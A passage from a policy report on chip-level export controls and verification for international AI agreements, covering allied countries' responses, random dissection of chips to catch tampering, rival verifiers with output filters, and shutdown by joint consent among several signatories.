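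The proposals most likely gave Beijing a convenient public argument for a policy it already had, and perhaps made that policy somewhat firmer. Nobody can measure the second effect, because American export bans, Chinese subsidies and better Chinese chips all pushed in the same direction at the same time. Opponents of the Act therefore can't blame tracking for all of Nvidia's lost Chinese sales, but tracking could still reduce sales there, since chips sold lawfully to China could carry the mechanism too.

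### Malaysia, Singapore, the Gulf and Europe

Export enforcement depends less on China's acceptance than on cooperation from countries along the smuggling routes, because the checks are mainly meant to keep chips from reaching China. In public, those countries have mostly discussed licences and diversion, and have said little about mechanisms in the chips.

In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit, with 30 days' notice, for anyone exporting or transshipping high-performance AI chips of American origin. This helped Washington with enforcement while leaving Malaysian officials in charge. But 16 months later, BIS imposed its own licence requirement on chips going to Malaysia.

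Singapore's ministers said in 2025 that the country enforces multilaterally agreed export controls but has no legal duty to enforce another state's unilateral ones. They also said they would not tolerate companies using Singapore to evade other countries' controls, and Singapore prosecutors have charged people with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Given the ministers' distinction, Singapore would have more reason to help enforce a tracking rule backed by the Wassenaar Arrangement than one imposed only by an American statute.

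The Gulf states have accepted the most conditions, because they want the most chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided that they met strict security and reporting requirements. This is good evidence that a wealthy buyer will report to Washington in exchange for scarce hardware, but it does little to show that the buyer would accept an off switch, or keep reporting once it could buy elsewhere.

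European objections have been about unequal treatment and dependence. When the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on chip sales to some EU members in January 2025, the European Commission protested that the United States should see the EU as an opportunity, not a security risk. The Trump administration dropped the plan that May. When Washington suspended aid to Ukraine in March 2025, European politicians began to ask whether the United States could remotely disable the F-35 fighters they had bought. The Pentagon's F-35 office said there was no kill switch. But Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said he regretted helping to choose the aircraft, because Washington could ground it by withholding spare parts and software.

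Jarlov's worry applies closely to an operating licence, which also stops equipment by withholding something it needs. Engineers could probably build remote disablement, but Ansari rates it as speculative on political grounds because it would give a few chip-producing states power over everyone else's infrastructure. The same survey cites other countries' concerns about "AI protectionism" and American dominance. A location check raises less of this fear because a government that falls out with Washington would still have working chips.

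### Two different kinds of agreement

So far the question has been whether buyers will tolerate a control that the seller imposes. Some researchers envision a more ambitious use, in which rival states agree to limit their own AI development and use chips to check on one another.

| | Export enforcement | Mutual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | The exporting state | All the parties |
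| Which chips it covers | Those sold abroad | Every party's chips, including those made at home |
| Who has to trust the mechanism | The exporting state; buyers only have to accept it | Every party, both when it inspects and when others inspect it |
| Why parties comply | They need the chips | They want the others to be restrained too |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of advanced AI, and countries without a certificate could not import the best chips. Belfield would start with a registry and unique identifiers for chips, then add random audits, and only then on-chip features. The chip supply chain helps because one to three companies control many of its steps, whereas even the scarcest goods on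 the nuclear suppliers' control lists have at least six manufacturers.

The threat of losing imports works on a country that needs them. It would put less pressure on the United States, whose companies design the chips, or on China if it came to rely on its own chips. An agreement between those two would have to cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, and American officials would have to trust a mechanism in Chinese hardware. The US government has kept Huawei's equipment out of American telephone networks for years because of suspicions like those China now expresses about Nvidia.

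Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheats in such an agreement would be well-resourced governments, which can alter chips in ways that smugglers can't. According to Ansari, a state laboratory could rewire a chip's circuits with a focused ion beam, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical. The more serious danger is that a state would alter the design or interfere at the factory, so that every chip in a production run carried the same hidden change.

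### A verifier that both sides can trust

Nuclear arms control has a version of this problem. An inspector wants to confirm that a container holds a warhead, but the warhead's owner wants to keep its design secret. Engineers have built sealed devices called information barriers, which measure the container's radiation and show only a red or green light. Britain and Norway began working on one in 2007. The owner has to be sure that the device doesn't record anything secret, and the inspector has to be sure that the owner hasn't rigged it to show green. No arms-control treaty has yet relied on one.

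One answer is joint design, in which engineers from both countries would write the verifier's specification, review each other's work and publish the result, so that neither country could add a function alone. This would have exposed the Lotus arrangement and might have exposed the weakened algorithms in Crypto AG's machines. It gives less protection against a flaw that one side notices and keeps to itself. It also doesn't show whether the factory has followed the design, which is a particular problem for China if the factory is in Taiwan.

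Inspectors could check the factory's work by picking finished chips at random and taking them apart. Suppose that each party may not use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and that a batch contains 100,000 chips with the performance of an H100. In the earlier example, a developer needed 10,000 such chips for 289 days to reach the limit. A government that wanted to hide a run of that size would have to alter the meters in about 10 per cent of the batch. If inspectors dissect 44 chips, the chance that they pick at least one of the altered ones is

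1 − 0.9^44 ≈ 0.99

At $40,000 each, the 44 chips would cost $1.8 million, out of a batch worth $4 billion.

The inspectors also have to be able to recognise an altered chip. In 2023 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy tested a way to do this. One group made 40 small changes to the design files of four chips, and the other looked for them by comparing the files with electron-microscope images of the real chips. The second group found 37. The three it missed were all in the most finely made chip, which came from a 28-nanometre process, and the H100's process is several generations finer. Dissecting more chips would not help inspectors find a change they can't see. The method also requires the manufacturer to hand over its complete design.

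These results favour putting the verifier on a separate, simpler chip. The Bochum group found every change on chips made with older processes, which several countries, including China, can use. Nvidia or Huawei would have to reveal only the design of the small device that monitors its AI chip, not the design of the AI chip itself. But Ansari reports that the highest level in one proposed scheme for auditing AI, which includes destructive tests of hardware samples, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

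The two sides could also each build a verification device and use both. In an American data centre, a Chinese device would read the chips' records and determine whether the chips complied. An American filter would sit between that device and the outside world and let through only a yes or a no. China could trust the answer because it had built the device that produced it, and the United States could rely on its own filter to let little else out. If the Chinese device were designed to leak a 256-bit key through its daily answers, it would need more than eight months at one bit a day, and every false "no" would start a dispute. The filter would also have to send answers at fixed times, because the device could otherwise encode information in delays.

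This arrangement still depends on which chips are connected to the checker. An owner could connect 10,000 compliant chips and run the forbidden job on others in the next building, so somebody has to count the chips and trace the cables. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a pair of rival verifiers on a large AI cluster, or shown that they could keep up with its traffic.

### Stopping chips by joint consent

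A treaty could also give its parties the power to shut down chips used to break its rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, can only report violations and leave the response to governments. Requiring joint consent is supposed to make a shutdown acceptable by ensuring that no country can order one alone.

Requiring both countries to sign does not work when there are only two. If a shutdown order needed both signatures, the country accused of cheating would refuse to sign it, and if every licence needed both, either country could shut down the other's chips by refusing.

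Adding neutral parties helps. Suppose the United States, China and three neutral countries can each sign licences, and a chip runs as long as any two of them sign. It would stop only if four of the five refused. The United States could stop Chinese chips only by persuading all three neutral countries, and China could not block the decision by itself. But if either rival cheated, one ally among the three would be enough to keep its chips running, so the scheme would depend on which countries both rivals accepted as neutral.

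Such a system has been proposed but not built. Ansari notes that its designers would have to decide who stores the keys and what happens when a signatory doesn't answer. They would also have to decide whether a government at war would let its chips depend on foreign approval, which is hard to imagine.

Scher and Thiergart judge that most ways of verifying an AI agreement need years of research first. Physical inspection is the main exception, since it could begin with today's equipment. Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers could also reveal violations that no device would record. Fewer governments would have to agree if most AI chips stayed in a few countries, as they do now. But those governments would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings. Measuring from abroad how long a chip takes to reply does not require that access.
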